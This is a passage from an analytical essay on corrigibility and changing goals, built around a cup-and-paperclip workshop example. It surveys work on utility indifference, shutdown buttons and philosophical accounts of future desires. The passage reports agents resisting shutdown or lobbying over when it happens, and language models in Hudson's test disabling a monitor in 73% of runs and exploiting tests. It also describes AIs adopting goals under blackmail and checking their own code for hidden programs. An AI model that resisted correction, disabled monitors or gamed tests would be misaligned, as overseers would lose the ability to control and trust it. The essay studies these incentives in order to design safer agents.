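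Miller and colleagues argue that the behaviour that best serves an agent's goal sometimes includes changing that goal. This can look contradictory, because it seems a cup agent could keep its goal and simply adopt whatever behaviour would produce more cups. But in their example, a villain will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different utility function. The villain has a scanner that can read utility functions, so pretending would not work.

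Blackmail gives an agent a more ordinary reason to change its own goal. Suppose an agent in the workshop has the goal of making cups on all ten days, with no switch. At the end of day 6, a blackmailer threatens to smash its six machines unless it hands over 5 cups. The agent would end with 19 cups if it complied and only 12 if it lost the machines, so it complies. But suppose it had earlier publicly added a term to its goal that makes giving a blackmailer anything as bad as losing a hundred cups. It would then certainly refuse. The blackmailer would gain nothing by smashing the machines and would leave it alone, so the agent would make all 24 cups and end with five more than if it had cared only about cups.

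The defence can go wrong. If the blackmailer doesn't believe in the new goal, or smashes the machines out of spite, the agent gets 12 cups when it could have had 19. If q is the chance that the change deters the blackmailer, it pays when

24q + 12 · (1 − q) > 19, or equivalently q > 7/12.

Miller and colleagues also note that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand, and an agent that could never give in to demands would find it hard to buy anything. They describe a similar problem with stubbornness. In a game where two players must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that has changed itself so that it can't bear to take less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other player has made the same change.

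The failed bargain in the workshop has the same structure as another of Miller and colleagues' examples, in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. The AI would only lose by rewarding her after she had been nice, so she doesn't believe the promise and isn't nice. The AI can solve this by visibly changing its goal so that it strongly prefers to keep its word. A good reputation might work instead, but they think it would be less effective for an agent that can rewrite itself, because such an agent could cheat today and regain everyone's trust tomorrow by altering its goal.

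In the workshop, the earlier self is in Alice's position. The later self would gladly make itself trustworthy, but it doesn't exist until the building is over. Only the earlier self, or whoever scheduled the switch, could write a dislike of breaking bargains into the new goal, and the earlier self would rather write in a love of cups. So the bargain may depend on the designer, who could write the new goal so that the later self honours reasonable obligations to the earlier one.

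### One stable goal for both selves

Perhaps the agent should have one goal instead of two. Stuart Armstrong's post *Closest stable alternative preferences* starts from a claim he calls "almost a theorem". Subject to quite a few caveats, an agent that maximises the expected value of a single utility function has no reason to redesign itself, while any other agent is under pressure to become that kind of maximiser because others can exploit it. He suggests asking which stable design an unstable one would turn into, and whether that design would still have the properties its makers wanted.

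The post presents this as an area for research and offers no new result, but it sketches two ways an idealised agent might stabilise itself. Both are useful for thinking about the cup agent.

The agent could make one "ultra choice" at the start, picking a complete rule for how to respond to everything it will ever observe. A cup agent that could bind itself to such a rule on day 1 would choose to make cups on all ten days. This is stable, but it effectively cancels the switch and does nothing for the later goal.

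Alternatively, the agent could remember its past decisions and refuse any new one that, combined with them, would result in a loss. The agent that lost out by trading both before and after its goal changed would then refuse the second trade and keep its three cups. By then it no longer wants cups, so it avoids exploitation by keeping things it considers worthless.

It is also unclear which stable goal is the closest. The one nearest to what the agent wants is "always cups" before the switch and "always paperclips" afterwards, and an outsider who looked at the whole ten days might choose the dated goal. Armstrong reports that an agent which nearly maximises one utility function may settle into maximising a different one, so stability alone doesn't protect an agent's original goal.

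One compromise would be to combine both goals in a single utility function, with a weight on each. In the workshop this works badly if the weights are fixed. A machine can make cups or paperclips at the same rate, so the later self makes only the product with the larger weight. Suppose the new goal from day 7 gives cups a weight of 0.49 and paperclips 0.51. The later self then makes only paperclips, as it would have done without the compromise. If the weights are swapped, it makes only cups.

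Dividing the output works better. Suppose the new goal requires the agent to use a tenth of its output after the switch to make cups. A machine built on day 4 now brings the earlier self 1.2 cups instead of 1, so it builds a fourth machine and makes cups by hand on days 5 and 6. The earlier self ends with 10.25 cups and the later self with 11.25 paperclips, compared with 9 and 10.5 without the merger. Neither has to trust the other, because making those cups is part of what the later self wants. If the new goal reserved half of the output for cups, the earlier self would get 15.75 cups, but the later self would get at most 8.25 paperclips, which is fewer than without the merger.

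Miller and colleagues imagine a case in which a merged goal later fails. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and to make it binding, each changes its goal to give half the weight to the other's product. Both expect this to produce more of what they originally wanted. Then a powerful third AI, which wants thumbtacks and no paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their merged goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The AI that originally wanted paperclips has consented to both changes and now wants to rid the universe of them.

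To prevent this, the AI could have included a rule in its merged goal from the start that it must never accept a further change that would be worse by its original goal. Miller and colleagues point out that such a rule may limit how much others trust the AI, particularly if it makes the merged goal easier to undo. An ally would also have to worry about a hidden program that restores the old goal after a while. The AI might share this worry, since by then it would share the ally's wishes, and might spend resources searching its own code for anything its earlier self had left there. A paperclip maker on day 7 would have the same reason to search the workshop.

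## Can an agent be designed to accept the switch and still prepare for it?

Someone who builds an agent and expects to correct its goal later wants the agent to accept the correction and to already have some of what the new goal will need. Researchers have worked mostly on getting agents to accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with its makers' attempts to change its goal or shut it down.

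If the designer already knows the new goal and the date, a dated goal makes the agent both accept the switch and prepare for it. An agent with the goal "cups until day 6, then paperclips" has no reason to resist the switch, because the switch is part of its goal, and it prepares as far as the weight w makes that worthwhile. The agent also can't move the date. If its goal were "cups until somebody presses a button, then paperclips", it would have a reason to meddle with the button whenever it expected to score better before the press than after it, or the reverse.

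Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this kind of meddling in a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. Each electric car earns 1 point, before or after the press. The press is due at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later or an earlier press. With these rewards, it lobbied for a later press. When Holtman made electric cars worth exactly 2 points after the press, the lobbying stopped, and at 2.5 points the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

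The problem is harder when the designer can't write down the later goal in advance, perhaps because the reason for the change will be a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

### Compensating the agent for the change

If a designer balances the two sides of the switch by hand, as in the factory with 2-point electric cars, the balance won't last. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a change of goal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed that the agent should work out the correction itself. His example was an AI wired to explosives by its makers, and he wanted it not to care whether the explosives went off.

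Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to some chance event. Call them E₀ if the event turns out one way and E₁ if it turns out the other. Armstrong leaves the utility u of the E₀ worlds alone and changes the utility of the E₁ worlds to

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where U is the average utility of each group. Both groups now have the same average, so the agent's choices before the event don't depend on how likely each outcome is.

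Soares and colleagues applied this to a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal U_N and a goal U_S for after the press. If it takes action a and nobody presses, it scores U_N. If somebody presses, it scores U_S + f(a), with

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

U_S cancels out on average, so the expected score of a is E[U_N | no press, a] whatever the chance of a press. Before the press, the agent therefore acts exactly like one that has the old goal and believes the button won't be pressed. It has no incentive to change the chance of a press, but also none to prepare for one.

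This weakness doesn't show in the basic workshop because the machines there can switch to making paperclips without extra labour. The compensated agent builds machines on all six days, as an agent that didn't foresee the switch would, and after the switch it makes 16.5 paperclips that it hadn't planned for. Suppose instead that the machines can make paperclips only with a die, a shaping tool that takes a day's labour to make. The agent has built five machines and must decide what to do on day 6.

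| On day 6 | Cups by day 6 | Paperclips on days 7–10 | Cups on days 7–10 if the goal stayed the same | Compensation | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a sixth machine | 7.5 | 12 | 16.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Make the die | 7.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 22 |

The agent builds the machine. Its later self has to spend day 7 making the die and ends with 2.5 fewer paperclips, but the compensation fully covers this loss. A dated-goal agent with w = 1 would make the die instead, because that yields 22 items rather than 19.5.

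Making the new goal more important wouldn't help. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent prefers any action that is even slightly better by the old goal, U_N, however bad it is by the new one, U_S. In their example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It wouldn't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines halt when somebody presses the button.

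Part of the problem is that the usual requirements don't include preparation. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states them for a change from any goal to any other. The agent should want to preserve the switch and its effect, but should not want to cause the switch to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed. An agent could meet all of these requirements and still reach day 7 without a die.

A known date also causes a technical problem, because the correction uses the value of an action *given that the switch doesn't come*, and that condition has probability zero if the switch is certain. Armstrong noticed that the calculation may then involve dividing zero by zero, and recommended tying the change to something like a quantum measurement, whose odds stay fixed. The table avoids the problem by using the number of cups the workshop would make if the goal stayed the same, which is defined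 even if the goal is certain to change.

Conditioning on "no press" also has a stranger flaw. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the agent's button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so conditioning on no press raises the plan's expected score to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they considered the failure to preserve equipment for the new goal harder to fix.

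### Investment in the car factory

Holtman's correction term uses a counterfactual of this kind. At the moment of the press, the term adds the value the agent could have obtained under its old reward function and subtracts the value it can obtain under the new one. With this term, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power he compared. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that.

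Holtman then let the agent invest by stopping production for one step to install an upgrade that doubled its output of petrol cars to 20 a step. The agent installed the upgrade even when it could only do so on step 6, too late to build any cars with it before the press. The simulated agent can predict the future perfectly and knows when the press will come, but this doesn't affect its investments.

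The agent made the opposite mistake with an upgrade for electric cars. It turned the upgrade down if it raised output from 10 cars a step to 15 or 20, but accepted it at 25, because 25 electric cars are worth more than 10 petrol cars even before the press. An agent that counted both periods would have gained from the upgrade to 20. Installing it on step 3 loses 20 points, but the extra cars in the first eight steps after the press are worth about 37 (at Holtman's discount factor of 0.9 per step).

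The agent didn't look after existing equipment either. In another run, something was going to disable electric production at step 10, and the agent could have prevented this at step 3 by building one fewer car. It didn't, so it built electric cars for three steps after the press and then built nothing.

Holtman's remedy penalizes the agent 10,000 points whenever it is in a position from which an agent with the new goal couldn't score at least 5. With the penalty, the agent gave up the one car and protected its electric production. A similar rule in the workshop, with a minimum of 13 paperclips, would get the agent to make the die. But the agent can check the minimum only if it has the new goal's formula. A designer who has the formula and a fixed date could write a dated goal instead, so the penalty is mainly useful when the timing can be influenced.

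He also tried paying the agent only nine tenths of the compensation. This time the agent chose between two equally priced sub-agents to run a second petrol assembly line, one that would obey a stop signal and one that wouldn't. The agent was indifferent between them with full compensation. With nine tenths, it chose the one that could be stopped, but it also resumed a little lobbying.

The die involves the same trade-off. If the agent gets a share c of the compensation, it scores 19.5 + 4.5c with the sixth machine and still scores 22 with the die, so it makes the die if c is below 5/9. In that case it would give up almost 2 cups to prevent the switch, because it could have scored 24 without it. At c = 0.9, the agent doesn't make the die and would give up less than half a cup to prevent the switch.

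### Agents that leave the switch out of their plans

Everitt and colleagues, whose grid of rocks and diamonds appeared in the previous section, get a similar result by changing how the agent predicts its own actions. Their "TI-ignoring" agents (TI stands for time-inconsistency) are designed not to foresee how the switch will change what they do.

According to Claim 3 of the paper, such an agent has no instrumental reason to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. As in Claim 2, a future reward function could matter to the agent only by affecting its later actions, but this agent assumes it will carry out its whole plan under the present one. It also ignores anything it might learn from a future reward function, so Claim 3 doesn't need Claim 2's third assumption, that the function is uninformative.

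In the grid, this agent has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with its rewards, and it ends up gathering diamonds. But it can waste a lot of work by pushing rocks into the goal area for several steps and then having to clear them out to make room for diamonds. In the workshop, it would build six machines and no die.

The training method may determine whether an agent takes a coming change of goal into account. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, values a situation by the best action available there. A related algorithm, SARSA, values it by the action the agent actually takes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore a coming change, while some variants of SARSA may take it into account. They add that an agent that ignores changes won't protect its reward function from accidents.

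A more recent design can start from almost any goal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first gives the agent a free option to refuse updates, so that it has no reason to spend anything on preventing them. The agent then estimates Q(s, a₀), the value by its original goal of taking action a in situation s while refusing. Its new reward for the action is

Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses.

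The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, and it doesn't care about any later reward. With δ = 0.1, the sixth machine scores 24.1 if the agent accepts the switch and 24 if it refuses. The die scores 22.1 and 22 in the same two cases. The agent therefore accepts the switch and builds the machine.

Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal rules out any preparation. A goal is corrigible only if guaranteeing its survival through every official update would never change which actions are best. An agent that makes a die because an update is coming does not have a corrigible goal, since it would have built a machine if its goal were guaranteed to survive. The partly compensated agent suggests why someone might want such a strict definition. Once its plans depended on how well it would achieve the new goal, it also had a reason to care whether the switch happened.

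Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they planned to do this. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. They still tried to cheat about 90% of the time, which the original goal rewarded. This is decent evidence that models can follow such a goal when a prompt states it explicitly, but Hudson leaves it to later experiments to train a model to have the goal.

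### Learning a goal that stays the same

If the designer can't write the later goal down, the agent could have the fixed goal of doing what the designer wants and treat each instruction as evidence about what that is. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes one version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an agent work for the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent infers it from what the person does and may still be unsure at the end.

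Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can't change what it should expect to learn. They consider two ways to build one. In direct learning, the agent infers the intended goal from the user's data. In the counterfactual version, it follows the goal the user would have given it if it had behaved according to some fixed, safe policy. All the agents so far behave differently in the grid:

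| Agent | What it does about the correction | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | makes both of its rewards positive | rocks and diamonds |
| Plans around its later self | avoids the user | rocks |
| Ignores the coming change | neither seeks nor avoids the user | diamonds |
| Direct learner | goes to the user as soon as it can, if it knows the update is trustworthy | diamonds |
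| Counterfactual learner | predicts what the user would have taught it under the safe policy | diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues count it as an advantage of both kinds of learner that they can anticipate an evolving objective. Suppose the designer will announce on the evening of day 6 whether he wants cups or paperclips from then on, and the agent gives paperclips a probability of p. The die brings 2.5 more items if he wants paperclips and 2 fewer if he wants cups. The agent makes it if

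2.5p > 2 · (1 − p), or equivalently p > 4/9.

This agent accepts the announcement and prepares for it, but it also has a motive to find out early what will be announced. With p = 1/2, it expects 22 items if it has to wait for the announcement and 23 if it can learn the answer before day 6 begins, so it would give up almost a whole item for an early answer. Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent might interrogate its user forcefully for such information.

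They list other drawbacks:

- A direct learner depends heavily on its starting beliefs and on its assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects the intended goal. It never observes the true reward, so it can't check those assumptions against data, and the designer has to supply them.
- It ignores any update it considers uninformative. This is sensible if the update really is a mistake, but with bad assumptions it may ignore a good one.
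- A counterfactual learner can ignore a genuine order. Suppose the designer asks for paperclips only because the agent has filled the warehouse with cups. If the safe policy was to stand idle, there would have been no glut of cups and no order, so the agent carries on making cups.
- Both methods can take a lot of computing power.

Soares and colleagues make the more basic objection that an agent may be unsure about its goal and still resist correction of the rule it learns by. They imagine an agent meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would be willing to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being turned off to stop it drugging them.

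Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would anticipate updates that arrive through its learning process but ignore the possibility that somebody might change that process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. This may be the most promising design when the designer can't yet state the later goal, since the agent would fail to prepare only for changes to the learning process. The proposal is only a sketch, and the agent would still need reasonable starting beliefs about what the user might want.

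### Building the change into a gamble

Stuart Armstrong's post *One weird trick to turn maximisers into minimisers* describes an agent that tries to get as much of something as possible until a set time, and as little as possible afterwards. Let X be an event outside the agent's control which has a small probability ε and which the world settles at that time. X counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent maximises

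u# = (2/ε) · X · u − u.

Suppose u counts cups and ε is 0.01. A cup is worth 199 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, for an expected value of 1, so the agent starts by making cups. Once the agent is nearly sure that the event hasn't happened, each cup is worth about −1 and the agent wants as few as possible. Its utility function never changes, so it has no reason to resist the switch. But in one case out of a hundred, the event does happen and the agent wants cups even more than before.

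Armstrong notes that before the set time, the agent would sacrifice some u to keep its options open. With a hammer, it could smash its cups whenever X turned out to be 0, which would make each cup worth 1.99 on average instead of 1. It would therefore give up nearly half its cups to get the hammer.

To reduce this effect, he multiplies the first term by a large number Ω. With Ω = 100, a cup is worth 199 without the hammer and 199.99 with it, so the agent would give up at most one cup in 200. But the agent also needs stronger evidence before it reverses. With Ω = 1, it reverses when the probability of X = 1 falls below 0.5%, and with Ω = 100, only when it falls below 0.005%. The designer can use Ω to control how much the agent prepares, but has to know the later goal, which here is the opposite of the first.

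A reversal in an agent's goal doesn't always change how it should prepare. Suppose an agent can't make or destroy paperclips in its first week, and should want many of them on Monday, few on Tuesday and many again from Wednesday. One commenter pointed out that if its goal specifies these days, the agent might spend both Monday and Tuesday building infrastructure, because it can't change Tuesday's count and will want paperclips by the time it can make them.

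### Averaging the present and later goals

In a draft, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes that an AI should score each option by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it would have afterwards. He takes the method from Richard Pettigrew's work on how people should make choices that will change what they value.

In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, and the outcome will score 1,000 under both its present and future utility functions. If it accepts a new goal that values staples at 10 each, it will make 500 staples. This outcome scores 500 under the old goal and 5,000 under the new one. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, so the AI accepts.

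An agent that maximizes the average of its old and new goals' scores accepts the switch if scores under the new goal are high enough, which Goldstein calls sweetening. In the basic workshop with free conversion, keeping the old goal gives 24 cups, while switching gives 7.5 cups and 16.5 paperclips. If the goals have equal weight and a paperclip scores 1 under the new goal, switching averages only 12, compared with 24 for keeping the old goal, so the agent would refuse if it could. It accepts only if a paperclip scores more than about 2.45. If it can't refuse, it prepares for the switch because paperclips already count in the average. With equal weights and a score of 1 per paperclip, it would make the die.

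Sweetening also gives the agent a reason to seek out a generous new goal or manipulate people into giving it one. Goldstein's first remedy is to give a new goal less weight the more generous it is. In his example, if a staple scores 10, the AI is indifferent when the present goal has about 89% of the weight. If a staple scores 100, that figure rises to about 99%.

This can produce an agent that accepts the switch and prepares for it. If a paperclip scores 10 in the workshop, the agent is indifferent to the switch when its present goal has about 90% of the weight, and it then prepares like a dated-goal agent with w of about 1.17. But the weights that make it indifferent depend on the circumstances. If a fire destroyed all six machines at the end of day 6, keeping the old goal would score 12 and switching about 11.4, so the agent would want to refuse. The designer would have to keep adjusting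 the weights, which requires knowing the new goal.

Goldstein's other remedy is to have the agent consider its later goal only when judging actions that take little effort, such as accepting an offer from the designers. The agent would judge more laborious actions by its present goal alone. This should discourage elaborate manipulation, although Goldstein admits that the agent might still try many small, easy manipulations. The remedy also discourages preparation. Spending a whole day on a die would presumably count as laborious, so the agent would judge the die only by its value for making cups and build another machine instead.

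## Does a goal one will have later give a reason to act now?

A designer can build an agent that averages its present and later goals, as Goldstein proposes. The cup puzzle's creator makes the stronger claim that an intelligent agent would give weight to its later goal even if nobody built it to. If he is right, the present-goal agent is making a mistake on day 1, however well it plans.

### The argument for starting now

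Put together from *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* and his other exchanges, the author's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes.
2. A desired outcome is one that the agent's goal will favour when the outcome arrives.
3. The agent knows that from New Year its goal will be to produce paperclips.
4. It therefore knows that having plenty of paperclips after New Year is a desired outcome.
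5. It can bring this outcome about by starting the factory now, and this takes nothing away from its cups.
6. So an intelligent agent starts the factory now.

Step 1 is a definition, and steps 3 and 5 come from the story, so the argument depends on step 2. The commenter who objected that nobody desires paperclips before New Year's Eve rejected step 2. On the usual reading, a desired outcome is one the agent favours when it makes its choice.

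The author defended step 2 in his exchange with Mercator by imagining a newly switched-on paperclip maximiser that doesn't yet know what a factory is. He thought it might recklessly destroy a few paperclip factories if it judged everything by its present values, but would be careful if it allowed for what it might value later. Mercator replied that this agent wants paperclips all along and will only learn more about how to get them, so its present goal already gives it a reason to be careful. He added that an agent can only predict its future goal, not consult it, and that if it predicted it would come to see factories as useful, it would treat them as useful straight away.

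That last point holds for changes of opinion but not for the switch. The cup agent can be certain that it will want paperclips in January without learning anything new about what paperclips are good for.

An older thread, *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, contains the best-known kind of reply. A student choosing a degree wondered whether to plan for the values they expected to have later, just as an investor buys gold if its price is going to rise. A commenter asked the student to imagine that somebody will break in tonight and rewire their brain so that they want to commit mass murder. The commenter said the student wouldn't buy knives today, while they still look sane, but would warn someone who could stop them. The commenter concluded that what you care about is what you care about *now*, which may include having your future desires satisfied.

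The gold comparison fails because the investor wants money on both dates. The knives example shows that step 2 isn't always true, but it doesn't show that later goals never count. The student pointed out that murder is terrible for everyone else, and said they might well prepare for a harmless change. The commenter answered that other people's wishes also count only because the student cares about them. Someone who wants to climb Mount Everest, he said, doesn't lie down on a sofa just because he has heard that he will be rewired to enjoy it. He seems right that the climber has no reason to give up the climb, though it might still be sensible for the climber to buy a sofa for later.

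### Ice cream, broccoli and an unfinished novel

For some choices, step 2 is clearly correct. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Monday but knows that he will prefer dark chocolate ice cream by Friday. If he is ordering for Friday, he should order the chocolate. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli, saying, "Then I would end up eating it and I hate it!" This is funny because his goal of enjoying his food would stay the same.

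Some economists treat every apparent change of values this way, a view Pettigrew calls the Unchanging Utility Solution. On this view, a person always values the same underlying thing, and only what supplies it changes. To cover careers and causes as well as ice cream, the underlying thing has to be very general, such as getting whatever one wants at the time. The value of a life is then the sum, over all its moments, of how far the person is getting what they want at that moment. In the workshop, this view gives a dated goal.

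Pettigrew rejects this as a general rule and gives two counterexamples:

- Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will want very much to have finished a novel, though she won't value the writing itself. Once it is finished, she will no longer care. At no moment does she get what she wants at that moment, so under the rule her novel is worth nothing. Pettigrew thinks it would still be perfectly rational for her to write it.
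- Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Her values would stay as they are in the first job, which would suit them fairly well. In the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and the job would suit those new values slightly better. The rule therefore requires her to join the police, however much her values would have to change.

Chinara's case does more damage to the argument about the factory. On day 6 the present-goal agent wants cups to exist on day 8. Step 2 gives this wish no weight, only because the agent will no longer have it on day 8. Someone who plants an oak or works on a cathedral may have the same kind of wish, and we don't usually call them unintelligent.

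### Nagel's timeless reasons

Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, argues from reasons rather than from desires. Suppose you are going to Italy next summer and will have a reason to speak Italian there. Nagel holds that you therefore have a reason to learn it now, even if you feel no desire to. He considers this reason timeless, so it supports whatever would help at any date. The present is only one time among others, so someone who ignored their later reasons would treat their later self as less real than their present one.

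His opponents are Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, who hold that only present desires give reasons. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, lists three results of their view that Nagel found absurd:

- You can have a reason to prepare for something that you know you will have a reason not to do.
- You can have no reason to prepare for something that you know you will want to do.
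- You can have a reason to do something that you know you will have a reason to undo.

The foresighted cup agent illustrates the last two. On day 6 it sees no reason to build a machine that would make two paperclips for its later self, and it will lock its machines if it can, even though its later self may try to break the lock.

MacIntosh defends the Humeans, and one of his cases is almost the same as the cup agent's. In it, a person will inevitably come to hold value V\* instead of V as they grow older, and satisfying V\* would rule out satisfying V. He thinks the person should serve V first and V\* later, and that reason never requires them to serve both at once. The later value can still affect what they do now. They may already want their later desires to be satisfied, or satisfying a later desire may be a means to something they want now. For example, a writer who wants to write well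 may buy food today because being hungry later would make writing harder.

Otherwise, they have to work around the later value as they would a force of nature. MacIntosh's example is a person who most wants a demanding career but foresees a strong desire to have children, which would probably ruin that career. They should train for a less demanding career, because if the demanding one were ruined, they would be left with temporary jobs. The cup agent that builds three machines instead of seven is similarly working around its later goal.

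A defender of Nagel can answer that this makes prudence optional. If a traveller doesn't care what happens to her next summer, MacIntosh can't say she is making a mistake by skipping the lessons, even if she knows she will fall ill in Rome and be unable to explain what is wrong. The objection is good, but her case differs from the switch because she wants to be understood and to get well on both dates, while the cup agent has no comparable aim that continues from December into January.

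*A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) discusses an example of Nagel's that is closer to the switch, in which a person has a brief desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Nagel considered this a clear case of irrationality, and the present-goal agent's wish for cups on day 8 looks rather like it. But Humeans can't dismiss all present desires about the future, because they use such desires to explain prudence. The paper argues that they can accept both the persimmon desire and the desires that explain prudence.

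Nagel's view also doesn't support the answer "now" by itself. As MacIntosh explains, Nagel thinks acting on a desire is rational only if the desire is justified by something good in what it aims at. The agent will want paperclips after the switch, but nothing in the example makes paperclips worth having. Nagel's view would give the agent a reason to build the factory now only if satisfying the later self's desire were itself good.

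### Parfit, and what happens to past desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, which contains the Russian's story, Parfit compares two theories. According to the self-interest theory, you have most reason to do whatever would be best for your life as a whole, counting every part of it equally. According to the present-aim theory, you have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what you want now.

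Parfit thought the self-interest theory was in an awkward middle position because it allows reasons to depend on who you are but not on when you are choosing. According to the theory, you have a reason to care about your own life that you don't have to care about a stranger's. Its defenders have to explain why time should be different.

He also asked whether past desires count. He imagined someone who for years wanted above all to be a poet but no longer does. The desire was never conditional on his continuing to have it. Most people would say he no longer has a reason to write poems. But if a reason disappears along with the desire, it is hard to see why it should exist before the desire does. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) takes a more inclusive view, that a prudent life is one in which a person best coordinates and satisfies past, present and future desires.

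In the workshop, counting past desires makes a big difference. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to what it wants on each of the ten days. It wants cups on six of them and paperclips on four, so a cup scores 0.6 and a paperclip 0.4, whenever the agent makes them. If it followed these scores throughout, it would make 24 cups, for a total of 14.4. The schedule with 7.5 cups and 16.5 paperclips scores only 11.1. An agent that was neutral between its past, present and future would therefore never start the paperclip factory. If the paperclip period lasted seven days instead of four, it would make paperclips from day 1.

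A self-interest theorist can avoid this by counting experiences instead of desires. The former poet can't add pleasure to his youth, but he can still arrange some for next year, which explains why only the future matters to his choice. This reply doesn't help the cup agent, whose goal is to have cups rather than to enjoy them.

The present-aim theory has a difficulty too, because it seems to let people ruin their later lives without being irrational, provided that they don't care now. Parfit replied that a critical version of the theory can require certain desires, and that concern for your own future might be one of them. For the cup agent, this would mean giving paperclips some weight in its goal on day 1. The theories then disagree only about how large w should be and whether reason can require it to be above zero.

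### Choosing between lives

Both theories become harder to apply if your choice affects what you will want. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests this could happen if marriage gives you perfectionist ideas that your own marriage doesn't live up to, while staying single leaves you with less exacting standards.

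Suppose that if you married, you would rate married life 6 and single life 8. If you stayed single, you would rate single life 4 and married life 7. Whichever you choose, you will prefer the other. Bykvist's solution is to ignore how you would rate a life you aren't leading. That leaves 6 for marriage and 4 for staying single, so you should marry.

One objection is that people can be satisfied with a life because they have learned to expect little. If marriage made you so undemanding that you rated everything 9, the case for marrying would look stronger, which seems wrong. Bykvist can reply that he is only asking what is prudent. Someone may have other reasons to refuse a contented life, as the mountaineer did. The cup agent also can't use his solution to decide what to do, because its goal changes halfway through whichever life it chooses. It will have two sets of feelings about that life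 and will still have to combine them.

Pettigrew combines them by treating a person as a group. In a short summary of his book, Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. Each self i gives a utility Uᵢ(s) to a whole state of the world s, including its past and future. The utility to use in making decisions is a weighted average,

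U(s) = α₁ · U₁(s) + α₂ · U₂(s) + … + αₙ · Uₙ(s),

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to their present beliefs. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs, because a rational person's present beliefs already take account of the evidence, including what they know about their other selves' opinions. But a self whose values the decision ignored would have grounds for complaint.

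Because each self judges whole states, this method can give Chinara a reason to write her novel. Her working selves all want her to have finished a novel, and their wishes count even though her later self doesn't care.

In the workshop, let α be the weight of the self that wants cups and 1 − α the weight of the self that wants paperclips. Suppose the later self gives a paperclip k times the score that the earlier self gives a cup. From day 7 the later self acts on its own goal alone, so before the switch the agent plans with

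w = k · (1 − α)/α.

These are the results for k = 1, using the building rule for a dated goal and breaking ties in favour of making a cup:

| Weight α of the earlier self | w | Machines by the end of day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4/5 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 6 |

If α is below 1/2, w is above 1. The agent might then abandon cups on the first morning, provided its later self also values paperclips made before the switch. Step 2 would never have this effect, because it applies the day 1 goal to items made on day 1.

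Choosing k is a problem because multiplying all of the later self's scores by ten changes nothing about what that self would do, but makes w ten times as large. Pettigrew acknowledges that many people doubt whether comparing scores makes sense, even between selves of one person. One convention scores each self's best possible outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. The earlier self could have at most 24 cups. If the later self counts paperclips from all ten days, it could also have at most 24, so k is 1. If it counts only those made after the switch, it could have at most 16.5, so k is about 1.45.

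Pettigrew discusses another objection, which he credits to Hild, that the method can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a sealed box holds either silver or brass paperclips. The agent's later self will value one kind at 10 and the other at 0, and it will always favour the kind that isn't in the box. Since it won't know this, it will value the unopened box at 5. If "getting the box" counts as a single outcome, the average includes a 5, but if "getting silver" and "getting brass" count separately, it includes a 0. In the first case the agent would choose the box over an alternative worth 2 to every self, and in the second it would choose the alternative. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. Here that gives the box a value of 0, which is surely right, since none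 of the selves wants the paperclips inside.

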